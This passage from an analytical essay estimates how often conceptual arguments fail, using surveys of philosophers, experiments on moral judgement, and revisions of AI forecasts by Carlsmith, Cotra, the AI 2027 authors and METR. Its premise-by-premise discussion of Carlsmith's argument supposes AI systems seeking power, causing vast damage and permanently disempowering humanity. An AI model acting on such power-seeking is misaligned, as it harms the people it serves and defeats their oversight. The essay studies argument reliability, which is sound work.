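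In the table, 91.5% of philosophers chose a listed answer about the external world and 8.3% chose a different one from the leading answer, so at least 9% of those who chose a listed answer were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 27% for free will and 64% for what makes actions right. Pooling all 30 questions from 2009 gives about 34%, so even if the leading answer was always correct, about a third of philosophers' definite answers were wrong.

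The 34% is a minimum, and the true figure could be far higher. If all philosophers agreed, the minimum would be zero, but they could still all be wrong. But the 34% also depends on the answers excluding one another, which is doubtful for some questions. About 15% of respondents in 2020 endorsed a combination of answers on what makes actions right, since someone can think that both duties and consequences matter. The surveys also concentrated on famous disputes. A survey on whether people can know things that are false would have given a much lower figure.

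The 34% also measures error in people's views, not the failure rate of arguments. Suppose 60 philosophers accept a claim and 40 reject it, and journals have published 10 arguments for the claim and 30 against. If the claim is true, 40% of the philosophers are wrong, but at least 75% of the arguments are unsound, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. The 10 arguments for the claim might be unsound too, since people can be right for bad reasons. If journals had instead published 30 arguments for the claim and 10 against, the minimum would be 25%. Estimating the failure rate of philosophical arguments from disagreement would require counting the arguments on each side, and the PhilPapers surveys counted only people.

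Specialists don't necessarily do better than their colleagues. Among respondents who chose between theism and atheism in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, against 17% of other philosophers, so most of one group must be wrong. Studying the arguments may have convinced the specialists, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say their data can't show which. The same question arises about people who study AI risk, who were often worried about it already.

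### What a majority is worth

A 60 to 40 split does not imply a 40% chance that the majority view is false. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved that if many people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is very likely to be right. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, around 40 of them will be wrong, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. So the error allowance for a majority view can be small even when individuals are often wrong.

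The theorem also implies that if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that nobody has good reason to think philosophers do better than chance on many of their questions. She accepts that their judgements may be independent enough for the theorem to apply, since philosophers read one another but seldom adopt a view just because a colleague holds it.

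Her doubt comes from experiments on how people judge evidence about their existing beliefs. In a 1979 study, people read two invented reports, one showing that the death penalty deters murder and one showing that it doesn't. Supporters found the first more convincing, and opponents the second. Later experiments found that more intelligent people were no less prone to this bias. If philosophers are like everyone else, many will finish an inquiry believing what they believed at the start. Their reliability then depends on whether they started with the right view, which nobody can check without already knowing the answer.

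Some philosophers do change their minds, as Frank Jackson did when he gave up his own well-known argument that the mind is not entirely physical. Smith replies that the bias is only a tendency, so it makes such conversions rare but not impossible. Scientists have the same bias, but she thinks they agree more about what counts as evidence, and that data eventually settle their disputes. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston kept revising their theory until it could no longer account for new experiments.

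Smith expects the bias to matter most for questions on which people have strong convictions before they study them, such as religion or the proper role of government, and less for abstract questions such as the rules of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Whether AI will destroy humanity is probably closer to the first kind, since many people find the idea either absurd or frightening before they read an argument about it. If she is right, the majority opinion among philosophers about an AI risk argument wouldn't be much evidence of whether it was sound.

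### Why philosophers have not converged

Chalmers argues that philosophers have converged less on the truth about their big questions than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have on theirs. By convergence he means a rise in agreement over a period, and he counts a question as big if people in the field thought it was big when the period began. Using their view from that time makes the comparison fairer, because disagreement is part of what makes a question seem big today.

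Chalmers compares progress on two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 unsolved problems, of which mathematicians have clearly solved around ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have not reached general agreement on any of its problems. Chalmers admits that a proper test would need surveys from 1809 and 1909, for the sciences as well as philosophy. He thinks that if opinion has drifted towards the truth, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers had true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809.

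His immediate explanation is that philosophers can almost always reject a premise. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, which are hard to deny. Strong conclusions in philosophy nearly always need a further premise that opponents can easily reject. Philosophers sometimes start by rejecting the conclusion, then work backwards to find which premise they have to deny. Crude versions of a theory disappear, but more sophisticated versions replace them, so the dispute continues.

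An argument that fails to convince its opponents could therefore still be sound. Chalmers thinks a good argument can sometimes give someone knowledge even if equally capable people reject it. Carlsmith's critics can likewise reject his claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones without giving up any of their other beliefs, and they could do so whether or not the claim was true.

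Chalmers then asks why philosophical questions leave so much room for denial. He considers seven explanations, and thinks all of them may be partly correct but that together they are incomplete. The explanations have different implications for using philosophy's record to judge arguments outside philosophy.

| Explanation | Chalmers's doubt about it | What it would mean for AI risk arguments |
|---|---|---|
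| Questions leave philosophy once people find a way to settle them | The new sciences often leave the original big question open | Philosophy's record is worse than that of conceptual questions in general |
| There is no objective truth to find | This may hold for parts of ethics, but hardly for everything | Where it holds, nobody is wrong and the minimum error disappears |
| The two sides mean different things by the same words | A real dispute often remains once they clear this up | Both sides may be right, and better definitions would help |
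| Philosophical questions are far from any data | So are mathematics and much of theoretical physics | Premises that people can test should do better |
| Careers, training and loyalties keep disputes alive | Scientists have these too | A small, close-knit community may have the same trouble |
| Something about human minds blocks agreement | Nobody has said exactly what it is | The risk is similar if the questions trip people up in the same way |
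| Evolution did not prepare people for philosophy | It did not prepare them for abstract mathematics either | Reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of mind may be equally unreliable |

### Replies on behalf of philosophy

Many philosophers think they disagree so much because questions leave philosophy once somebody can answer them. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics were all once part of philosophy. Suppose philosophers once discussed 100 questions, and new sciences settled 60 of them. A survey of the remaining 40 would make it look as if philosophy never settles anything. The 34% minimum would then exaggerate how often people go wrong on questions that started out as conceptual.

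This reply is better evidence that philosophical questions can be settled than that philosophical arguments are reliable. People mostly settled the questions that moved from philosophy to other fields by experiment, measurement or formal proof, which AI risk arguments tend to lack. Chalmers adds that the hardest part of some of these questions stayed in philosophy. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body.

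Other philosophers think their colleagues agree far more than the surveys suggest. Bryan Frances says in *Extensive philosophical agreement and progress* that they agree on many reasons for and against particular views, elementary truths about basic notions, and claims with many conditions attached. Daily Nous, on its page *progress in philosophy*, quotes his later claim to have listed 200 facts about philosophical matters that virtually all philosophers know and other people don't. Daniel Stoljar thinks people overlook old agreements because a new problem often has the same name as one that philosophers have already solved. On his account there have been several mind-body problems, and philosophers agree on the answers to some of them.

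Chalmers accepts that philosophers agree on many smaller points, especially negative ones. A standard example is that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has good reasons for a true belief but is right only by luck, and most philosophers concluded that this person doesn't know. But even on this point, 23.6% of those who answered the 2020 survey's question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned towards justified true belief.

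Philosophers' agreement on smaller points is still useful to someone judging an AI risk argument. If philosophers reliably spot bad inferences and refute overly general claims, their criticism can show that an argument is unsound. Their agreement helps less with arguments that seem to survive criticism, since an AI risk argument has to establish a positive conclusion about what will happen.

Dellsén and colleagues defend philosophy without disputing how much philosophers disagree, arguing that a field can make progress while disagreement grows. If 100 experts all accept a false theory and 50 of them switch to a true one, agreement falls but the number who are right rises from none to 50. They also see no reason why progress should require a fixed level of agreement. If 80% counts as a consensus, a rise in support for a true theory from 75% to 85% creates a consensus and a rise from 65% to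 75% doesn't, but both changes convince the same number of people.

On one account, publishing something that would help a reader understand a question better is enough for philosophical progress, even if no expert changes their mind. If so, a correct argument about AI risk could be progress even if every expert rejected it.

That is a good defence of philosophy, but it doesn't help much with setting an error allowance. In the example with 100 experts, half are still wrong after the change, and an outsider can't tell which half. Dellsén and colleagues themselves say that disagreement can make it impossible to tell which developments are progress. They also discuss the view that people should become less confident when equally capable and well-informed people disagree with them. On this view, people should generally not take a side when experts are about evenly divided.

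### Which AI risk premises resemble philosophical questions

Some of Carlsmith's premises resemble the questions that divide philosophers more than others do. Whether people will be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070, and whether companies will have strong incentives to deploy them, are ordinary predictions. Evidence about them will accumulate, and past technology forecasts are a better guide to their reliability than disputes about free will. These predictions can still be hard to make. Predictions about incentives belong partly to economics, and Herman Cappelen, a co-author of *AI Survival Stories*, has claimed that economists agree no more about their big questions than philosophers do.

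The fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage, is also a prediction, and the dollar figure makes it easier to check. The fifth, that this power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, is a prediction that nobody can confirm in time to act on it. People can still look for smaller failures that should come first, so the premise is closer to an engineering forecast than to a question about the existence of God.

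The sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, looks the most philosophical, because on Carlsmith's definition it depends on what makes a future good. Philosophers disagree about this. In 2020, 53% of those who answered thought that well-being consists of several objective goods, 19% that it consists of getting what one wants, and 13% that it consists of pleasant experience.

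But people with incompatible theories often agree about a particular case. The 2009 survey included the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Philosophers were badly split over what makes actions right, but 68% would switch the trolley and only 8% would not. Similarly, most theories of well-being may imply that permanent disempowerment would be terrible, in which case Carlsmith's 95% for this premise would be reasonable even though the theories conflict.

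The third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, mixes engineering with philosophy. It uses terms such as "goal" and "understand", which philosophers have long argued about. In the Chinese room, a thought experiment by John Searle, a person who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. In 2020, 67% of respondents said there was no understanding in the room and 18% said there was. Carlsmith's systems have to understand what they would gain from power, but only in the sense that they accurately predict the consequences of their actions. People on either side of the Chinese room dispute can accept that a machine might do this.

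Premises are more vulnerable when the conclusion depends on what a word means. The weak version of instrumental convergence, that power is useful for many goals, resembles the heavily qualified claims on which Frances says philosophers agree. The strong version, that power would be worth seizing even if that meant destroying humanity, is much more contestable. Svarc's example of the father is a counterexample to a careless inference from the weak version to the strong one, much as Gettier's cases were counterexamples to the old definition of knowledge. There is good reason to apply philosophy's record of disagreement to an argument that depends on this inference, even if all its other premises are ordinary predictions.

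## Tests of philosophical arguments and judgements

Surveys of philosophers' opinions can't show which philosophical arguments failed. Some philosophers have tried to determine this directly by setting a standard for a successful argument. Others have run experiments on the judgements that arguments use as premises.

### Persuading a neutral audience

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen judges arguments by imagining an ideal debate, which Hu describes in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* One person argues for a claim and another argues against it, before an audience that has no opinion on it. Everyone present is honest, has unlimited time and patience, and is as intelligent and logical as possible. An argument for the claim succeeds if it can convince this audience despite the opponent's best efforts.

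Van Inwagen holds that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets this standard, because philosophers would not disagree as they do if such arguments existed. Daly, in *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, quotes his remark that metaphysics has no established facts to teach except facts about what people have thought. Van Inwagen believes the same is true of the rest of philosophy. The metaphysician David Lewis also denied that there are "knockdown" arguments in philosophy. Ballantyne (2013) points out in *Knockdown Arguments* that philosophers nevertheless often write as though they had proved their conclusions.

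If van Inwagen is right, every argument for a substantive conclusion fails his test, but some of them may still be sound. His audience comes from our own time and culture and shares its common beliefs, some of which may be false, so an argument could persuade this audience and still have a false conclusion. An ideal Victorian audience, for example, might have accepted Lord Kelvin's mistaken estimate of the Earth's age. A sound argument could also fail the test if the audience had no reason to accept one of its true premises.

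Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, reject both van Inwagen's standard and the inference from disagreement. They object that the standard would count even the best argument anyone could hope for as a failure. Such an argument would be short and obviously valid, with premises that everybody knows. Van Inwagen's ideal listeners would know the premises too and, being perfectly logical, would have drawn the conclusion before the debate, so the argument would have no neutral audience to convert.

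Hu replies that people can know two things without putting them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that people leave flowers on graves, but never have thought that people leave reproductive organs on graves. An argument can succeed by making such a connection obvious. Kelly and McGrath anticipated this reply and thought ideal listeners would notice the connections in a short argument. Hu answers that perfect logic doesn't guarantee that two ideas will come to mind together, and that the listeners might get their unlimited patience only when the debate begins.

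The objection to the inference matters more for error rates. Kelly and McGrath argue that even if the standard is correct, disagreement among actual philosophers is not a good reason to think that every argument fails it. Actual philosophers are busy and often committed to a view before they hear the argument. Van Inwagen's ideal audience is neither, so an argument could persuade that audience even if actual philosophers still disagreed about it.

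Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find the standard interesting but too strict. Hu, who defends the standard, mentions the worry that real people can't know how an ideal audience would respond. That makes the standard of little use for counting failed arguments, whether in philosophy or about AI risk.

### One refutation that most philosophers accept

Philosophers have had more success showing that a claim is false. One example is Gettier's case against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a traveller looks at a station clock at noon and it reads twelve. The clock has always been reliable, but it stopped at midnight. Her belief that it is noon is true and she has good reasons for it, so the definition implies that she knows the time. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't, so they reject the definition.

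The refutation works because the definition covers every possible case, so a single exception defeats it. Any replacement must also have no exceptions. Philosophers proposed repairs to the definition, and new counterexamples defeated them.

This success carries over to AI risk arguments only if they make equally general claims. The claim that a more intelligent species always dominates a less intelligent one can be refuted by pointing out that elephants don't dominate beetles, but someone who claims only that it usually does can accept the exception and lower the probability a little. Most of Carlsmith's premises are hedged in this way, so critics are more likely to change his probability estimates than to refute him outright.

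Even Gettier's refutation depends on the judgement that the traveller doesn't know the time. Experiments have found that people without philosophical training often judge such cases differently from philosophers. *Putting Gettier to the test* (Turri, 2013) describes three explanations that philosophers have offered. The two groups may mean different things by "know", one may be judging the cases badly, or one may not be reporting its judgement frankly. Those who blame the laypeople usually point to philosophers' training in judging imaginary cases. Philosophers call this the expertise defence, and researchers have tested it.

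### Whether expertise steadies a judgement

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Order should not affect whether an action is right, but it changed the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem. In one, somebody flips a switch to save five people. In the other, somebody saves them by pushing a hiker in front of a runaway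 boxcar or by dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor.

Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 (slightly good) when participants saw that case first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it after one of the others. Among those who saw the pushing case, 24% rated pushing and flipping the switch equally when the switch case came first, and 45% did when it came second. The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other academics.

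Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and then had to wait 15 seconds. They took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said they already had a stable opinion. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated the two actions equally when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The difference between the two groups' order effects could be due to chance.

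The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version a disease will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described how many would be saved, only 32% did. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

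People might reasonably answer differently depending on the wording if they took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because answers moved towards an even split when the scenario came second, even though the words still meant the same thing.

The 2015 study did not reproduce the 2012 finding that order affects whether philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. Arguments usually rely on general principles, and the evidence that irrelevant factors change philosophers' principles is weaker than the evidence that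 they change verdicts on single cases.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that philosophers, unlike laypeople, already know these cases, so the two groups are not doing the same task. She concludes that the findings do not threaten philosophical expertise. Her objection weakens the comparison between the groups, but philosophers still gave different answers to the same question depending on what came before it.

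Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for more kinds of influence. They randomly assigned each participant to a positive or a negative version of five scenarios. In one, a man can save five swimmers by making a noise that draws a shark towards him, but the shark will kill a fisherman on the way. Participants said whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved (positive version) or the fisherman being killed (negative version).

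Across the five scenarios, the wording influenced both philosophers and laypeople. It influenced laypeople somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a strict test, wording changed the philosophers' answers only in a scenario modelled on the disease problem. The shark wording affected laypeople and not philosophers, though Wiegmann acknowledged in the comments that this result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers may have a real advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which ones without doing the experiment.

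Philosophers could still judge better than laypeople even if they are just as easy to sway. Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) defend philosophical expertise this way in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, and report that an experiment with 484 philosophers and non-philosophers supports their view. But for one bias in how people interpret words, Eugen Fischer and colleagues found that philosophers' judgements were not appreciably more accurate than other people's, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* (2022).

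These experiments all tested quick verdicts on short stories. Writing or criticising an argument takes longer, which leaves more chance to notice a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Checking the inferences in an AI risk argument is closer to that task than to giving a quick verdict on a story.

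### Repeating the surveys

Such studies belong to a field called experimental philosophy, whose findings replicate fairly well. Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis* reports that 20 teams in eight countries repeated a representative sample of 40 studies and replicated about 70% of them, compared with about 35% in a similar psychology project. With only 40 studies, the true rate for experimental philosophy could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%.

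A successful replication shows that people give the same answers again, not that the answers are right, so a 30% failure rate is not the error rate for philosophy that this comparison needs. For example, successfully replicating the well-known effect of wording on people's answers to the disease problem is evidence that their judgements are unreliable. The 30% could apply to a premise of an AI risk argument if the premise came from a survey of intuitions, but not to the reasoning built on it.

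### Retracted philosophy papers

Philosophy journals rarely retract papers. In *Retractions in Philosophy Reported in the Retraction Watch Database*, Kubalica and Łyszczarz (2022) found that philosophy made up 0.48% of the database's records, or roughly 160 of nearly 34,000. They considered this enough only for a case study. According to DR2 Blog's *Practices and Malpractices* (2020), the humanities as a whole accounted for about 1.9% of the database's retracted documents in March 2020 (412 of 21,381), while basic life sciences accounted for 70%.

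These are shares of all retractions, so they don't give the proportion of philosophy papers that journals retract. Calculating that would require a count of published philosophy papers. If there were at least 160,000, the rate would be at most one in a thousand.

The usual reasons for retraction in the arts and humanities are plagiarism and authors recycling their own work. Retraction Watch's *Does the philosophy literature have a plagiarism problem?* mentions 14 retractions for a single philosopher, Martin Stone, which would be almost a tenth of the 160. Plagiarised work often stays in print. Daily Nous' *It's All Too Hard to Get Plagiarizing Philosophy Publications Retracted* describes editors who had never received a retraction request, had no procedure for one, or seemed more concerned with protecting their journal's image. Retraction notices can also be hard to use. *Retractions in Arts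 and Humanities* examined 343 cases and found that many could not be identified or located.

Copying an argument doesn't make it unsound, so an error rate estimated from these retractions would mostly measure how often philosophers are caught plagiarising.

### What error rate the tests support

The disaster experiment comes closest to giving an error rate. The two wordings describe the same choice, so if one programme is better, it is better under both. If the gamble is better, 21% of philosophers were wrong under one wording and 68% under the other, an average of about 45%. If the safe programme is better, the average is about 55%. Either way, about half the answers were wrong, unless both choices are acceptable.

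That rate is for single judgements on a problem that psychologists devised to show that wording changes the answer. Most judgements are probably easier, and an argument may not depend on any such judgement. None of these tests therefore supports a general error rate for conceptual arguments, but they justify allowing more room for error when an argument depends on one reaction to an imaginary case.

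Carlsmith's probabilities could be sensitive to wording too. He gives a 40% chance that AI systems' power-seeking, once it has caused great damage, will go on to disempower humanity permanently. Someone could ask one group of informed readers for the chance of disempowerment and a similar group for the chance that humanity avoids it. If the groups answered 40% and 75% on average, the second answer would imply a 25% chance of disempowerment. Using 25% instead of 40% would lower Carlsmith's total from about 5% to about 3%, with no new evidence about AI.

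## Revised forecasts and probability estimates in AI risk research

Carlsmith's total estimate was about 5% when he made his report public in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note to the abstract that put the figure above 10%. Other AI forecasters have also revised their numbers, which gives some evidence of how often such numbers are wrong.

A forecaster may revise an estimate because somebody found a mistake in it, because new evidence arrived, or because the forecaster now weighs the same evidence differently. Only the first kind of revision counts towards an error rate. For example, a doctor who raises the estimated chance of pneumonia after seeing an X-ray is not correcting a mistake.

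### Carlsmith's doubling

Carlsmith gave no reason for the change in his note. If he still multiplies the same six probabilities, he must have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, which mostly concern how hard it is to build safe systems and what unsafe ones would do. Even if he had become certain that people could build the systems he describes by 2070 and would have strong incentives to do so, the total would have risen only to 9.9%.

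Carlsmith need not have changed his mind very much to move from 5% to 10%. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 50%, and the fourth from 65% to 81%, would be enough. His central estimate had already varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He may also have come to trust the argument more, since the original 5% included some discount for error. An outsider can't tell whether he found a mistake, learned something new or changed his judgement, so the doubling is little evidence about error, even though this is the best documented probability in the field.

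### Cotra's forecast from brains

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained her revisions in far more detail. In 2020 she estimated when people would build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts like hers are relevant to Carlsmith's first premise.

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody knew the amount, so she averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible. One guess was all the computation animal brains have performed over evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

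In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed seven reasons for expecting it sooner, roughly in order of importance, and the top four were changes in how she thought about the problem. The most important was that she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, but came to think that automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their work ten times faster would cut that to one year. Some of the ten-year shift therefore came from a change in what she was forecasting, and that part doesn't mean her original estimate was wrong.

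Two of the other reasons were new evidence. Larger models had kept improving as expected, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions. Only one reason was plainly a mistake. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected useful computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, which would make up a tenfold error in less than two years.

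Cotra also described social pressures on her estimate. She was tempted to revise it too little because a large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement. But most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. Forecasters who hear such one-sided criticism tend to find only the mistakes it points to.

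The most serious fault was in a part of the model that Cotra's update left mostly unchanged. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good systems with less computation, and she had assumed that this saving was equivalent to having about 30% more computation each year. Scott Alexander reports on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the research organisation Epoch later measured the gain at about 200% a year. Together with somewhat faster growth in computation itself, this raised the estimated growth in useful computation from 3.6 times a year to 10.7 times. Over five years, that multiplies the total by about 140,000 instead of 600.

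In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson that shared many of Cotra's assumptions. The model's median date for AI as capable as people moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's underestimate of efficiency gains was partly a mistake and partly due to a lack of data. She relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered the figure to 30% because she thought progress would be slower for transformative AI, since nobody could yet train such a system and work directly on reducing the computation it needed. The adjustment went the wrong way, but even the unadjusted figure was far too low. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching an old image classifier.

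She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Readers noticed this weakness years before anyone showed how much it mattered. One reader of the 2022 update had heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year, and asked whether she still believed the old rate. Another commenter, Nostalgebraist, had noted in passing how little research supported the figure while arguing that her model depended too heavily on computer chips getting cheaper.

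Alexander treats the date as the model's main failure, but nobody has built transformative AI, so neither 2052 nor 2030 has been proved right or wrong. He favors 2030 partly because it matches what people now expect, and he has a stake in that expectation because he helped write AI 2027. The model's growth rates are a stronger ground for criticism because they can be compared with measured rates.

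### The AI 2027 timeline model

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may go on to kill everyone. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The group also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive, which it defined as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

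The AI 2027 model starts from time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had found that time horizons were doubling at regular intervals. AI 2027 gave a probability of about 40% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

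The critic who showed what this implies was titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym. The authors set the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the doubling time at 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

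This stays below 45 months however large *n* is, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years and reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029. The table compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, using a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Time horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
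|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | About 130 work-years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | About 140 million work-years | 180 | 44.3 |

On this curve, the starting point hardly matters. An AI that could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before 2030, even if the job required tasks lasting a trillion years. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 ran the forecast's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035 because other simulated futures used slower curves.

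Although the curve gives an impossible result in the long run, titotal accepted that the authors could defend it as a short-run approximation, and that their model switches to another method once the time horizon is long enough. But he thought such an unusual curve needed good evidence, and found little. He fitted a different accelerating curve, with the same number of adjustable parameters, to METR's data. The two curves matched the past about equally well, but for 2030 one gave a time horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one. The authors had also given the 10% no range of uncertainty, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

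Eli Lifland replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. They gave titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to drop one of their arguments for faster growth, that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal had pointed out that earlier releases would make recent progress look faster than it was. They admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not closely represent their model's typical forecast. They also called their choice of curve "fairly arbitrary".

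They did not agree that the curve was implausible. Lifland thought going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years would probably be much easier than going from one day to ten, so he expected doublings to speed up eventually. He found titotal's alternative less plausible, and said it wasn't feasible to check every part of such a model against data. Even without the built-in acceleration, he put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. His updated model gave about 25–40%. The disagreement is about how far judgement should fill in for missing data, which the mathematics of the curve can't settle.

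The authors' medians moved later, from 2027 or 2028 in the original model to 2029 and 2030 under the updated model's two methods. The critique doesn't fully explain this change, because Lifland had put the updated model on the website on 8 June 2025, eleven days before titotal published, though the two sides had already been corresponding. The update allowed for uncertainty in the 10% and changed how much AI would speed up its own development. Most of the shift therefore seems to reflect a change of judgement about how to build the model, though treating the 10% as exact was a mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that titotal's points wouldn't significantly change their median, but later edited the reply to say that a significant change was plausible.

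titotal made a mistake as well. He accused the authors of leaving an important parameter out of their write-up, then found it in a table and apologised. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed his work but thought that he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

### METR's correction

The data behind such forecasts can also contain mistakes. METR estimates a system's time horizon by giving it about 230 tasks and recording how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the time a person needs for a task increases. METR usually reports the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

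METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The curves therefore dropped below 80% too early, which made the 80% time horizons too short, and for the strongest systems they dropped below 50% too late, which made those systems' 50% horizons too long. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

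The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a mistake on 3 March, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. METR had also changed its estimates in January, but because it had more evidence. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the horizon for the earlier Opus 4.5 from about 4 hours 48 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

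The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Other reasonable choices would have changed the estimate more. Using only the tasks METR has kept private gives about 7 hours, and one rough correction for errors in the human completion times gives about 7 hours 40 minutes. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons, which is some reason to expect that further corrections would lower them too.

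The corrected data are too imprecise to test AI 2027's curve. Ten months after the start, the curve's shrinking doubling times give an 80% horizon of about 78 minutes, before any extra speed-up from AI doing research. Constant doubling times give about 70 minutes. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6, released ten months after AI 2027, was also about 70 minutes, but it varies by up to a factor of two depending on the fitting method, so it can't distinguish between shrinking and constant doubling times.

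Cotra, who now works at METR, used the same measurements to predict on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she explains that she changed her forecast mainly because of the new evidence, but also found fault with her original reasoning. She had projected from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out in late November. She had also assumed two doublings a year, while the faster trend since 2024 implied about 43 hours.

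It may never be clear whether the new forecast was right, because METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra didn't raise all her estimates. In January she had estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Others thought this was too high, and after the new result she thought it was about right.

### Counting revisions

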